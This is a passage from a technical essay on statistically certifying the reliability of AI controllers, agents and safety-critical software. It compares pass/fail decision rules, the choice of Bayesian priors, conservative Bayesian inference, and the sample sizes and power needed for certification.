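| PPO-6M | 88.6% | Reject | 0.0046 | 31 | Reject |
| PPO-7M | 94.1% | Reject | 0.2415 | 100 | Continue |
| PPO-8M | 87.2% | Reject | 0.0005 | 30 | Reject |
| PPO-9M | 88.9% | Reject | 0.0046 | 31 | Reject |
| PPO-10M | 95.7% | Approve | 0.5729 | 100 | Continue |
| SAC-1M | 88.0% | Reject | 0.0016 | 30 | Reject |
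| SAC-2M | 99.0% | Approve | 0.9645 | 74 | Approve |

The two rules agree on ten checkpoints and differ on the two nearest the threshold. PPO-10M has an observed success rate above 95%, so the simple rule approves it, even though there is a 43% chance that its true rate falls short. The simple rule rejects PPO-7M, whose observed rate is 94.1%, but the Beta rule leaves it undecided because there is still a 24% chance that it meets the requirement. Jiang and Yang emphasize that the posterior makes approval harder, but it also makes rejection harder near the threshold.

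Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. By the binomial identity, a clearance probability of 0.5729 corresponds to 96 passes in 100. A hundred rollouts cannot produce a success rate of 95.7%, so that figure must come from a different sample. The discrepancy probably doesn't change the verdict. If the sample were 957 passes in 1,000, for instance, the clearance probability would be about 0.83, which is still too low for approval.

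The clearance probabilities of the rejected controllers also correspond to 100 rollouts each, although the rule ended their testing after 30 to 32. PPO-2M's probability of 0.0123, for example, is the value for 90 passes in 100 rollouts.

SAC-2M presents a bigger problem, because the stated rule could not have approved it at rollout 74. With no failures, approval comes at rollout 58, when the clearance probability first reaches 0.95:

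1 − 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.9515

If one of the first 58 rollouts fails, approval cannot come before rollout 92, and with two failures it cannot come within 100 rollouts. At rollout 74, a controller with a perfect record would have been approved 16 rollouts earlier, and one with a single failure would have a clearance probability of only 0.89. A probability of 0.9645 corresponds to 99 passes in 100, which does justify approval, but that approval would have come at rollout 92 if the failure was among the first 58 rollouts, and at rollout 58 if it came later. Either the reported stopping point is wrong or the program applied a somewhat different rule.

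The study illustrates well how the two rules can disagree, but it doesn't show which makes fewer mistakes. That would require knowing each controller's true θ, and Jiang and Yang leave measuring false approvals over repeated simulations to future work. This should be feasible in a simulator, where a hundred thousand more landings by PPO-10M would determine its success probability to within a fraction of a percentage point. The simulator is also deliberately simple, so even a correct approval would apply only to landings under the simulated conditions.

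### The cliff at the pass mark

With 100 trials and a threshold of 0.95, the Beta rule with δ = 0.95 certifies a system that passes 99 trials but not one that passes 98. A single trial still decides the outcome, as it did for the system with 820 passes in 1,000, so one could object that the calculation has only moved the cutoff from 95 passes to 99.

The objection is correct that a single pass can still change the verdict. Any rule that turns a count into a yes or a no must change its answer somewhere, and the evidence on either side of that point will be nearly the same. The clearance probability is 0.886 for 98 passes and 0.964 for 99. Publishing this probability beside the verdict lets readers see how close a system came.

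Raising the pass mark reduces false certifications but causes more good systems to fail. A system with θ = 0.95 is falsely certified 62% of the time with a pass mark of 95, but only 3.7% of the time with a pass mark of 99. A system with θ = 0.97, which should be certified, passes 92% of the time with the lower mark and only 19% of the time with the higher one.

The Beta rule makes fewer false certifications than simply comparing the observed rate with the threshold, but it fails to certify more models that are reliable enough. The evaluator sets the balance between these errors by choosing δ. Favoring fewer false certifications seems sensible for a landing controller, since a bad approval could end in a crash while a missed one only requires more simulation. If both errors were equally bad, a required probability near one half would be reasonable, and the Beta rule would then behave much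 like the simple comparison. The simple comparison can make the same two errors, but it doesn't require the evaluator to decide how to balance them.

Raising the simple rule's cutoff to 99% would not fix it, because the margin needed above the threshold shrinks as the number of trials grows. With exactly 100 trials, a 99% cutoff would give the same verdicts as the Beta rule. With 1,000 trials it would be far too strict, because the Beta rule then requires only 962 passes, or 96.2%. A system with θ = 0.98 would almost always reach 962 passes, but it would miss the 99% cutoff about 99 times in 100.

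### An inconclusive verdict

A plain yes-or-no verdict also gives the same answer for a system that has clearly failed to meet the requirement and for one that needs more testing. Jiang and Yang's rule separates the two. When it is applied to the clearance probability after 100 rollouts, 99 or more passes lead to approval, 91 or fewer lead to rejection, and 92 to 98 lead to neither.

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) builds the same idea into a testing tool for AI agents, using confidence intervals instead of a posterior. The tool calculates a 95% Wilson interval for the success probability. The verdict is "pass" if the whole interval lies at or above the threshold, "fail" if the whole interval lies below it, and "inconclusive" if the threshold falls inside the interval.

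Bhardwaj's example is an agent with an observed rate of 90% and a threshold of 85%. The table shows Bhardwaj's intervals, with clearance probabilities under a uniform prior added for comparison.

| Passes | 95% Wilson interval | Verdict | Clearance probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 | 0.789 to 0.958 | Inconclusive | 0.80 |
| 90 of 100 | 0.826 to 0.946 | Inconclusive | 0.91 |
| 180 of 200 | 0.853 to 0.935 | Pass | 0.98 |

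The observed-rate rule would have passed the agent all three times. The interval rule is somewhat stricter than a Beta rule with δ = 0.95. A 95% interval leaves out 2.5% at each end, so a pass requires about the same evidence as a clearance probability of 0.975.

The last case is closer to the threshold than the printed lower limit of 0.853 suggests. Bhardwaj's own formula gives 0.851 for 180 passes in 200, and with 179 passes the verdict would be inconclusive. One trial result can change the verdict here too, but a system that falls just short gets further scrutiny instead of failing outright.

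AgentAssay deploys a new version of an agent if it passes and the tests covered enough of its behaviour, blocks it if it fails, and refers the decision to a person if the result is inconclusive. Bhardwaj defends this referral as pragmatic, since a team may be willing to accept an uncertain result under human oversight. But some agents will then go live without meeting the statistical requirement. That may be reasonable for a release, but an inconclusive result should not lead to a certificate that states a success probability.

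How often a person has to step in depends on the number of trials. For routine use, Bhardwaj recommends at most 30 trials per scenario, combined with a sequential test meant to detect drops of 15 percentage points or more. If a team applied the interval rule to 30 trials with a threshold of 0.85, an agent would pass only with a perfect record, and 22 to 29 successes would be inconclusive. An agent with a true success probability of 90% would get an inconclusive verdict, and so need a person to step in, about 96% of the time.

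Bhardwaj's experiments don't show how the verdict performs near a threshold. In the comparison of testing methods, every agent passed every trial, so no system came close to a borderline decision.

A third verdict also creates a second boundary, and results can cross either one by chance. *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026) found this in a related problem, testing whether the confidence that language models report is informative enough to use. One check measures how often a model stays confident when its answer is wrong. If the observed share is 95% or more, the model's confidence signal counts as invalid when the lower end of a Wilson interval is also above 90%, and as "Indeterminate" otherwise.

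Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed confident on 23 of its 24 wrong answers. That rate, 95.8%, is over the limit, but the interval extends down to 79.8%, so the verdict was Indeterminate. Even a model that stayed confident on every wrong answer would need at least 35 wrong answers before the screen could classify its signal as invalid, and half of the 20 models had fewer. When Cacioli repeated the screening on random halves of the questions, only 6 of the 20 verdicts reproduced reliably.

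Some of that instability is expected, since a verdict should become less definite when half the data is removed. But it also shows that a middle category can keep a lucky count from looking like an established fact without making the verdict repeatable.

For a system very close to the threshold, an inconclusive verdict may be permanent. With 100 trials and a threshold of 0.95, a system with θ = 0.95 falls in the undecided range of 92 to 98 passes about 90% of the time. Testing longer barely changes this figure, because the boundaries move towards the threshold as fast as the observed rate does. The evaluator therefore needs a limit on the number of trials and a decision, made in advance, about what happens when the limit arrives. (Checking after every trial and stopping at the first approval also makes false certification more likely.)

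PPO-7M and PPO-10M both reached that limit with a verdict of "continue". The test allowed no more rollouts, so in practice an operator would have to treat both as not approved. Jarmak takes the same position on agents whose failures would be rare but severe. A deployment may never produce enough observations to show that such failures are rare enough, in which case the agent's own record can't justify giving it more autonomy, even if every outcome so far has been good.

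## How much the non-informative prior decides

Every clearance probability so far has come from a uniform prior, and some verdicts change under another standard prior. For 10 passes in 10 trials and a threshold of 0.80, the uniform prior gives a clearance probability of 0.914, which is below a required 0.95. The Jeffreys prior gives 0.968 for the same trials, so the evaluator certifies the system.

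Statisticians call both priors non-informative because they are meant to add as little as possible to the evidence from the trials. Their actual influence depends mostly on how many failures the evaluator has seen. The choice between them can decide whether a model is certified if there have been no failures, but it hardly matters after dozens.

### The three usual candidates

The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), gives every value of θ the same density because the evaluator has no reason to favour one over another. Bayes defended this prior on the grounds that it gives every possible number of passes in n trials the same probability, 1/(n + 1), before the trials begin. He thought this fairly described someone who knows nothing about the event.

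An evaluator who is indifferent about θ isn't thereby indifferent about other quantities that describe the same system. For example, if the system has to complete ten tasks in a row, its chance of doing so is θ¹⁰. A uniform prior on θ gives only a 6.7% probability that this chance exceeds one half, while a uniform prior on θ¹⁰ gives 50%.

The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), avoids this problem. Jeffreys' rule sets the density in proportion to the square root of the Fisher information, a measure of how well a trial distinguishes between neighbouring values of θ. For one pass/fail trial the Fisher information is 1/[θ(1 − θ)], so

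p(θ) ∝ θ^(−½) (1 − θ)^(−½)

Jeffreys' rule makes the prior proportional to the square root of the Fisher information. Moving from the pass probability θ to another scale φ, such as θ¹⁰, multiplies the Fisher information by (dθ/dφ)² and its square root by |dθ/dφ|. The same factor converts a density from one scale to the other, so two evaluators who apply the rule on different scales reach the same posterior from the same data.

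The Jeffreys prior depends on the test plan. It is Beta(½, ½) for a fixed number of trials but Beta(½, 0) if testing continues until the tenth failure, so the same passes and failures can lead to different clearance probabilities. The Beta(½, ½) density also rises without limit at both ends. It gives a 6.4% prior probability that the system's failure rate exceeds 99%, which few evaluators would believe of a system submitted for certification.

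The Haldane prior, Beta(0, 0), is named after the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane. It has no pseudo-counts, so the posterior mean is the observed pass rate. The prior is improper, meaning that it isn't a probability distribution, because the area under its density is infinite. If the record contains at least one pass and one failure, the posterior is still an ordinary Beta(s, n − s). If every trial passes, the posterior is improper too. As both pseudo-counts of a Beta prior shrink towards zero, the posterior after such a record concentrates at θ = 1, so in the limit a single pass would certify the system at every threshold below 1.

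### What they imply about high reliability

Before the first trial, the uniform prior assigns a 99% probability to a failure rate above 1%, although Botts describes it as the choice of someone who knows absolutely nothing about θ.

| Prior probability that θ exceeds | Uniform | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 20% | 29.5% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 14.4% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 6.4% |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 2.0% |

Under the uniform prior, the failure probability has a 9% chance of lying between 0.01 and 0.1 and a 0.9% chance of lying between 0.001 and 0.01. Each successive tenfold range is ten times less probable than the one before. Under the Jeffreys prior it is only about three times less probable, and under the Haldane prior successive ranges near zero get almost the same weight. The three priors therefore assume different things about how rare very reliable systems are, and a test without failures does little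 to correct those assumptions.

With a threshold of 0.95 and a required probability of 0.95, a system needs 58 straight passes under the uniform prior, as the landing controllers did. (The Clopper–Pearson bound, which uses no prior, requires 59.) Under the Jeffreys prior, the posterior after n straight passes is Beta(n + ½, ½), and 38 passes are enough. In SciPy, `beta(38.5, 0.5).sf(0.95)` gives 0.952, while 37 passes fall just short. Nearly all of the 20-trial difference comes from starting with half an imaginary failure instead of a whole one, since the imaginary passes hardly matter at such a high threshold.

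A longer failure-free test doesn't close this gap if the threshold rises with it. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) examines how far self-driving cars must travel without a fatality to show, at 95% confidence, that they are as safe as human drivers in the United States. Those drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. The classical calculation and the uniform prior both give 275 million miles. With the Jeffreys prior, which the paper says regulatory guidance suggests, the distance works out at about 176 million miles. The ratio of 275 to 176 is almost the same as that of 58 to 38.

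Failures bring the results under different priors closer together. The table gives the total number of trials, including failures, needed for a 0.95 posterior probability that the model's reliability exceeds 0.95.

| Failures | Haldane | Jeffreys | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 38 | 58 |
| 1 | 60 | 77 | 92 |
| 3 | 125 | 139 | 152 |
| 10 | 312 | 324 | 335 |

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in vehicle safety. In an example with one fatality, the uniform prior required 1.15 billion miles and the Jeffreys prior 948 million, a difference of about a fifth. With 43 fatalities and a different safety claim, the figures were 6.40 billion and 6.33 billion.

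### Priors from earlier systems

An evaluator who knows something about the system can build that knowledge into the prior. Botts lists Beta priors from three published reliability studies, Beta(3, 1), Beta(7.2, 0.8) and Beta(27.3, 0.5), and notes that the field has no consistent way of choosing a prior. The 0.95 test above would require 56 straight passes under Beta(3, 1), nearly as many as under the uniform prior. It would require 11 under Beta(27.3, 0.5), because that prior already puts a 90% probability on θ exceeding 0.95.

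*Applying Bayesian Reliability Demonstration Testing to Downhole Electronics* (Shrivastava and Balasubramanian, 2025), from the oilfield company Halliburton, builds a prior from the estimated reliabilities of four similar products. The electronics being tested must survive 27 years in a well, and showing 96.3% reliability at 80% confidence by the classical method would take more than 40 units and over 15 months. The four similar products had estimated reliabilities of 0.9953, 0.9926, 0.9644 and 0.9280. A Beta distribution with the same mean and variance has pseudo-counts of about 27.7 passes and 0.85 failures. With this prior, about nine units without a failure would be enough to meet the same target.

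The saving is justified only to the extent that the products are similar. Shrivastava and Balasubramanian accept a prior only if the new product's technology is similar or better, the earlier tests were at least as harsh, the test-design parameters are similar, and the expected failure modes match. They warn against "hopeful thinking" because the prior can dominate the result when so few units are tested.

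*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that using the old system's distribution as the prior for the new one gives optimistic predictions after testing, even if the assessor is certain that the new system is more reliable. An old software version's record is therefore not a cautious prior just because the new version is assumed to be no worse.

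An update that never makes a system less reliable can still lower the clearance probability for the same test results. Suppose the old system's θ was equally likely to be 0.99 or 0.50, and the new version passes ten trials. With the old distribution as the prior, the clearance probability at 0.95 is 0.999, because a system at 0.50 would almost never pass ten times in a row. Now suppose the update would leave a system at 0.99 unchanged but raise one at 0.50 to 0.94. The clearance probability is then only 0.63, because a system at 0.94 passes ten in a row 54% of the time, so ten passes are weak evidence that θ is 0.99 rather than 0.94.

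Hierarchical models, which estimate a shared prior from several related systems, also require the new system to be representative of that group. Littlewood and colleagues note that this is often hard to demonstrate for software.

### A point mass on perfection

No Beta prior with positive parameters gives any probability to θ = 1 exactly, so no run of passes can make it probable that the system never fails. To avoid this problem for scientific laws, Jeffreys proposed putting half of the prior probability on θ = 1 and spreading the other half uniformly between 0 and 1. *From Hume to Jaynes* explains that, with this prior, the probability that θ = 1 after n straight passes is (n + 1)/(n + 2).

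With the point mass at θ = 1, the clearance probability after n straight passes becomes 1 − τⁿ⁺¹/(n + 2). At a threshold of 0.95, ten passes are enough, compared with 58 under the uniform prior. A single failure rules out θ = 1 and returns the evaluator to the uniform prior, which requires 92 trials in total when one fails. *From Hume to Jaynes* objects that the size of the point mass is arbitrary and cannot be determined from data.

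Some systems give grounds for an informative prior. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) calls a system perfect if it will not fail however long it operates. A shutdown system might be perfect if it is simple enough for its designers to get right, and the claim is useful because it covers a whole lifetime of use. To be 99% sure of no failures in 100 demands, an assessor would otherwise need a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000, and for 10,000 demands about 1 in a million. An assessor who is 99% sure that the system is perfect can be at least 99% sure of no failures over any number of demands.

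Evidence that a product is perfect can include the record of earlier products from the same development process, although we know only which of those haven't failed yet, not which were perfect. There is no such evidence for LLMs, whose answers vary between runs.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Evidence from design or earlier use rarely justifies a full prior distribution over θ. An assessor may be able to defend a statement such as "I am 80% sure that θ exceeds 0.999" but nothing more detailed. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue that completing the prior with a convenient distribution adds unjustified assumptions. These assumptions may be harmless when the data outweigh the prior, but with few or no failures the conclusion is very sensitive to them.

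In conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), developed largely at the Centre for Software Reliability at City St George's, University of London, the assessor specifies only as much of the prior as the evidence supports. The calculation then uses whichever prior consistent with that partial specification gives the worst result.

The 2019 paper on road testing proves one such result, restated here in terms of success probabilities. Let g be a goal above the threshold τ, and let c be the assessor's confidence, before the trials, that θ is at least g. The assessor specifies nothing else about the prior, and the system passes all n trials.

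1. Every prior consistent with this statement splits into three parts: probability c at or above g, some amount m between τ and g, and the remaining 1 − c − m at or below τ. Each part affects the clearance probability only through its average likelihood. One can therefore replace it with a single point that has that likelihood, and the answer stays the same.
2. The assessor's statement fixes c but not m. Any probability between τ and g counts in the system's favour, so the worst prior has m = 0 and places everything outside c at or below τ.
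3. The chance of n straight passes is θⁿ, which rises with θ. The worst prior therefore puts the good part at its lowest permitted value, g, where the passes are least expected. It puts the bad part at its highest permitted value, τ, where they are most expected.
4. Bayes' rule for these two points gives the lowest possible clearance probability:

c gⁿ / [c gⁿ + (1 − c) τⁿ]

This reaches the required probability δ when

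n ≥ ln[δ(1 − c) / ((1 − δ)c)] / ln(g/τ)

Here are the results for a threshold of 0.95, a required probability of 0.95 and a goal of 0.99:

| Confidence beforehand that θ is at least 0.99 | Straight passes needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 19 |
| 50% | 72 |
| 10% | 125 |
| 6.4%, as under the Jeffreys prior | 137 |
| 1%, as under the uniform prior | 183 |

The last row shows how much the required number of passes depends on the shape of the uniform prior. An assessor who adopts the whole prior needs 58 passes, while one who keeps only the 1% probability it assigns to reliability above 0.99, and assumes the worst about the rest, needs 183.

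CBI can still require less testing than a uniform prior when the prior evidence is strong. With 90% prior confidence that self-driving cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, Zhao and colleagues found that 69 million fatality-free miles would show the cars to be at least as safe as human drivers, compared with 275 million under the uniform prior. With 10% confidence, the figure was 476 million. The 2020 paper suggests basing that confidence on the share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that later proved free of safety faults, with some caution about the quality of the records. This approach could apply to a simple backup that brings the car to a stop, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. No amount of failure-free driving can support a claim stricter than the goal of being a hundred times safer, because under the worst-case prior even the cars that meet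 that goal only just meet it.

Observed failures change where the worst prior puts its weight. A system that almost never fails is unlikely to have produced a failure, so the worst place for the good part is often the highest permitted θ rather than the lowest. If that value is 1, the likelihood of the good part is zero and no number of later passes can certify the system. Zhao and colleagues prevent this by capping reliability at one fatality per 10¹⁵ miles, arguing that a tyre or engine could fail even if the software were perfect.

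The number of trials required then depends heavily on the ceiling. In the example above, with 90% confidence in the goal, one failure raises the requirement from 19 trials to 94 if the ceiling is 0.999, and to 182 if it is 0.99999. For the case with 43 fatalities, CBI required about 79 billion miles, over ten times as many as either standard Beta prior did.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) compares the uniform prior with conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) for the claim that a system will handle its next 46 demands without failure. Under the uniform prior, 4,602 failure-free demands make this 99% probable. CBI kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure probability and used the worst prior consistent with them. This raised the requirement to between about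 39,000 and 47,000 demands, depending on the boundary between the upper two ranges. After nine failures, the uniform prior required about 46,000 demands and CBI at least 245,000. The ratio between the two requirements fell from roughly ten to a little over five and then levels off, whereas the ratio between the uniform and Jeffreys requirements approaches one.

Dividing the prior into finer ranges would bring the CBI answer back to the one from the uniform prior. The difference between the two answers therefore measures how much of the conclusion depends on details of the prior that the assessor hasn't justified.

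An assumption is conservative only for a particular claim, model and record. Salako and Muhammad stress that the worst prior for predicting future demands differs from the worst prior for clearing a threshold. Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, studied protection systems with two channels, one of which may be perfect. The assumptions stayed conservative when testing produced no failures, but after failures the predictions could become optimistic or useless. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that driving logs that record failures without separating false alarms from missed hazards can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

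### A range instead of one number

CBI gives the worst answer from a set of priors. Robust Bayesian analysis gives both ends of the range of answers, and the width of that range shows how much the answer depends on the choice of prior. Imprecise probability also starts from a set of priors, often called a credal set, and treats it as the assessor's actual state of belief.

One set of priors contains every Beta prior whose pseudo-counts (imaginary passes and failures) add up to two. The uniform prior, with one of each, is in the middle, and the priors at the extremes have almost two failures or almost two passes. For 9 passes in 10 trials and a threshold of 0.80, the clearance probability ranges from 0.38 to 0.91 over this set. For 820 passes in 1,000 trials at the same threshold, it ranges from 0.93 to 0.95.

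A wide range is a reason to run more trials, but the evaluator still has to choose the set of priors. If the set includes priors that assign probability 1 to failure, the lower end of the range is zero whatever the results, and the range gives no information about the system.

### Reporting the prior

An evaluator should publish the prior beside the clearance probability and check whether the verdict survives the other standard choices. The check takes three lines of code. These are the results for records that have already come up:

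| Record | Threshold | Uniform | Jeffreys | Haldane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 0.80 | 0.678 | 0.774 | 0.866 |
| 10 of 10 | 0.80 | 0.914 | 0.968 | 1 |
| 98 of 100 | 0.95 | 0.886 | 0.930 | 0.961 |
| 820 of 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.942 | 0.944 | 0.947 |

With a required probability of 0.95, the systems that passed 9 of 10 and 820 of 1,000 trials fail under every prior. The verdict on 98 of 100 changes only under the Haldane prior. For 10 of 10, the uniform and Jeffreys priors give different verdicts. The evaluator should then keep testing, since three more passes would raise the probability under the uniform prior to 0.956. The evaluator should also name the main prior before the first trial, because choosing between these two priors after ten straight passes would decide the verdict.

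At thresholds this high, the uniform prior is the strictest of the three, so a system certified under it would also be certified under the other two. A certificate based on the uniform prior therefore needs a stricter test, which the evaluator can get by solving the CBI formula for c. With 58 straight passes and a threshold of 0.95, the worst-case prior supports certification only if the evaluator was already about 63% sure that θ was at least 0.99. That figure drops to 24% with 100 straight passes and to 1% with 183. Readers who see the figure can judge whether anything known about the system before the trials justifies it.

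## Sample size, margin and the chance of passing

With a uniform prior, 58 straight passes earn a certificate at a threshold of 0.95 and a required probability of 0.95, and one failure raises the requirement to 92 trials. Anyone planning a test needs to know how the required number of trials grows with the threshold, the required probability and the number of failures, and how often a good system would pass. A test can be long enough to make certification possible and still fail most of the systems whose reliability exceeds the threshold.

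### Tests without failures

When a system passes all n trials, the uniform prior leads to the posterior Beta(n + 1, 1), whose density is (n + 1)θⁿ. Integrating from τ to 1 gives the clearance probability:

P(θ > τ | n passes in n) = 1 − τⁿ⁺¹

The evaluator certifies if this is at least δ, so τⁿ⁺¹ must be no more than 1 − δ. Taking logarithms, and remembering that ln τ is negative, gives

n ≥ ln(1 − δ) / ln τ − 1

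Rounded up to whole trials, the requirements are:

| Threshold τ | δ = 0.90 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 10 | 13 | 20 |
| 0.90 | 21 | 28 | 43 |
| 0.95 | 44 | 58 | 89 |
| 0.99 | 229 | 298 | 458 |

The number of trials needed increases down each column because it is roughly inversely proportional to the permitted failure probability, as it was for the protection system at Sizewell B.

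Moving across a row takes few extra passes, because each one multiplies the remaining doubt (1 minus the clearance probability) by τ. At a threshold of 0.95, 45 more passes cut the doubt tenfold, so 44 passes are enough for δ = 0.90 and 89 for δ = 0.99.

### The price of a failure

When the threshold and the required probability are both 0.95, certification takes 58 trials with no failures, 92 with one, 123 with two and 152 with three. The first failure therefore adds 34 trials, the second 31 and the third 29. The increase keeps shrinking towards 20, but never reaches it. A system exactly at the threshold fails an average of one trial in 20.

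*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer budget of this kind. It tests controllers that a vendor supplies as a black box, so the buyer can observe only their behavior. An episode (one trial) fails if the controller doesn't complete its task or exceeds a safety limit. The paper uses the Clopper–Pearson bound and requires 95% reliability at 90% confidence. The first two columns below come from the paper, and the other two give the chance that a controller with a known success probability would pass each test.

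| Failures allowed | Episodes needed | Chance of passing if θ = 0.98 | Chance of passing if θ = 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 40% | 16% |
| 1 | 77 | 54% | 18% |
| 5 | 184 | 83% | 25% |
| 20 | 538 | over 99% | 42% |
| 50 | 1,202 | over 99% | 65% |
| 100 | 2,275 | over 99% | 85% |

A uniform prior would need one episode fewer than the Clopper–Pearson rule in every row. With k failures in n episodes, the doubt under a uniform prior is the chance of at most k failures in n + 1 draws at the failure rate 1 − τ. The Clopper–Pearson rule uses the same chance with n draws, and each rule certifies when its chance is at most 1 − δ. The two methods are therefore nearly interchangeable for planning.

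The evaluator can't choose how many failures will occur, so the number of episodes has to come from a guess about θ. A test of 45 episodes can certify a controller that succeeds 98% of the time, but usually it won't. (GS and colleagues suggest starting small and adding episodes only while certification still looks feasible. That saves effort, though a test that grows in response to its own results no longer has the error rate of a fixed one.)

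Their experiments used 10,000 episodes for each controller and setting, which was far too many for some controllers and too few for another. For example, one controller for a simulated ant robot failed 0.81% of its episodes, so a test of 105 episodes with two failures allowed would have certified it about 95% of the time at the same confidence.

A controller for a simulated car failed 4.6% of its episodes, within the 5% limit, but was rejected because the upper bound on its failure rate was 5.1%. That bound includes a correction for testing each controller at nine noise levels. Without the correction, the bound would have been about 4.9% and the controller would have passed. To pass with the correction at the same observed failure rate, the controller would have needed about 15,500 episodes.

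### The pass mark as a rate

For larger tests it is easier to think of the pass mark as an observed rate. By the binomial identity, s passes earn the certificate when a count with n + 1 draws at rate τ has at least a δ chance of coming to s or less. That count has a mean of about nτ and a standard deviation of about √(nτ(1 − τ)), and for large n it follows a bell curve. The pass mark therefore lies z standard deviations above the mean, and dividing by n gives

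pass mark as a rate ≈ τ + z√(τ(1 − τ)/n)

Here z is the normal quantile for δ: 1.28 for 0.90, 1.645 for 0.95 and 2.33 for 0.99. With τ = 0.80 and δ = 0.95, the formula compares with the exact marks as follows:

| Trials | Formula | Exact pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 98.2% | 13 (100%) |
| 20 | 94.7% | 20 (100%) |
| 50 | 89.3% | 45 (90%) |
| 100 | 86.6% | 87 (87%) |
| 1,000 | 82.1% | 821 (82.1%) |

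For 20 trials, the formula gives a mark of 19 passes, but 19 passes yield a clearance probability of 0.942, just below the required level. It is safer to compute the exact mark when the sample is small or the threshold is very near 1. With fewer than 13 trials there is no mark, because even a perfect record falls short.

The margin above the threshold is about 7 percentage points at 100 trials and 2 points at 1,000. Halving it to 1 point would take 4,000 trials.

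### Power

The power of a test is the chance that a system with a given θ above τ is certified. If m is the pass mark, the power is the binomial probability P(s ≥ m | θ).

A system with a true success probability of 82% exceeds an 80% threshold, but even with 1,000 trials it earns the certificate only about 49% of the time. The pass mark is 821 successes, and the system averages 820.

To pass reliably, the system's usual score has to lie well above the mark. Its number of passes has mean nθ and standard deviation √(nθ(1 − θ)). Let y be the normal quantile for the power the evaluator wants, which is 0.84 for 80%. The system reaches the pass mark with that chance if

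nθ − y√(nθ(1 − θ)) ≥ nτ + z√(nτ(1 − τ))

Moving the terms in θ and τ to one side and dividing by √n gives √n(θ − τ) ≥ z√(τ(1 − τ)) + y√(θ(1 − θ)), and so

n ≥ [z√(τ(1 − τ)) + y√(θ(1 − θ))]² / (θ − τ)²

The numerator changes little as θ moves, while the denominator is the square of the margin between the system and the threshold. Halving the margin therefore takes about four times as many trials. For τ = 0.80, δ = 0.95 and 80% power:

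| True success probability | Margin | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 points | 83 |
| 85% | 5 points | 370 |
| 82% | 2 points | 2,400 |
| 81% | 1 point | 9,800 |

The formula also shows why a stricter δ requires fewer additional trials than a stricter threshold. For the system at 82%, raising δ from 0.95 to 0.99 increases the requirement from 2,400 trials to about 3,900. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.81 increases it to about 9,400, because that halves the margin.

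Comparisons between agents follow the same law. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates how many runs of a whole benchmark it takes to detect that one agent is better than another. With 80% power, detecting an improvement of 2 percentage points takes about 9 runs per agent, and detecting an improvement of 1 point takes 36.

*Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) tries to certify one recovery action as better than the alternatives after an agent has gone wrong. When the best action led by 40 percentage points, certification succeeded 40.5% of the time with 64 simulated continuations and 97.9% of the time with 128. With a lead of 6 points, it succeeded less than 0.1% of the time even with 512 continuations per action. Scaling 128 by the square of 40/6 suggests that the smaller lead would need about 5,700. The paper's certificate uses Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores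 the shape of the binomial distribution and so needs more data than a Beta posterior would. A sharper method would reduce the number of continuations needed, but that number would still grow with the inverse square of the lead. The paper describes leads of 5 to 10 points as typical and estimates that certifying a best action at those leads would take hundreds or thousands of executions per action, well beyond current evaluation budgets.

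For very high thresholds, comparing failure rates is more natural than subtracting success rates. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems, plans for a system that fails about half as often as the limit allows, and fixes the risks of wrong approval and wrong rejection before calculating the number of test cases. If the limit is a 1% failure probability and the system fails 0.5% of the time, the formula above gives about 2,000 trials for δ = 0.95 and 80% power. The failure-free test in the first table needs only 298 trials, but the same system would pass it just 22% of the time.

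A failure-free test therefore requires the fewest trials to earn a certificate, but it often fails systems that are only modestly better than required. A system with success probability θ passes all n trials with probability θⁿ. To have an 80% chance of passing a test designed for δ = 0.95, a system must have a failure probability about a thirteenth of the permitted one, whatever the threshold.

### More trials can lower the odds

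With 100 trials and a reliability threshold of 0.95, a system whose true reliability is 0.97 has only a 19% chance of reaching the pass mark of 99 successes. Even a system at 0.99, whose failure rate is a fifth of the maximum allowed, has only a 74% chance.

The system at 0.99 would be more likely to pass with fewer trials. A record with one failure passes from 92 trials onwards, but a record with two doesn't pass until 123, so each extra trial between those numbers only lowers the system's chance of passing.

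| Trials | Failures allowed | Chance of passing if θ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 58 | 0 | 56% |
| 92 | 1 | 77% |
| 100 | 1 | 74% |
| 122 | 1 | 66% |
| 123 | 2 | 87% |

Round numbers are therefore a bad choice for small tests. An evaluator who can run 100 trials should plan 92, and one who can run 120 should try to add three more. Running 100 trials instead of 92 makes false certification a little rarer, but it also makes the test stricter than required.

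### Predicting whether a certificate will be available

In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) build a planning method on this kind of power calculation. It applies to selective predictors, which answer only when they appear likely to be right and otherwise hand the case over, for example to a person. The certificate covers only the cases the predictor answers. Priye and colleagues distinguish a certificate's validity, meaning that it is rarely wrong, from its availability, the chance that the data will produce one.

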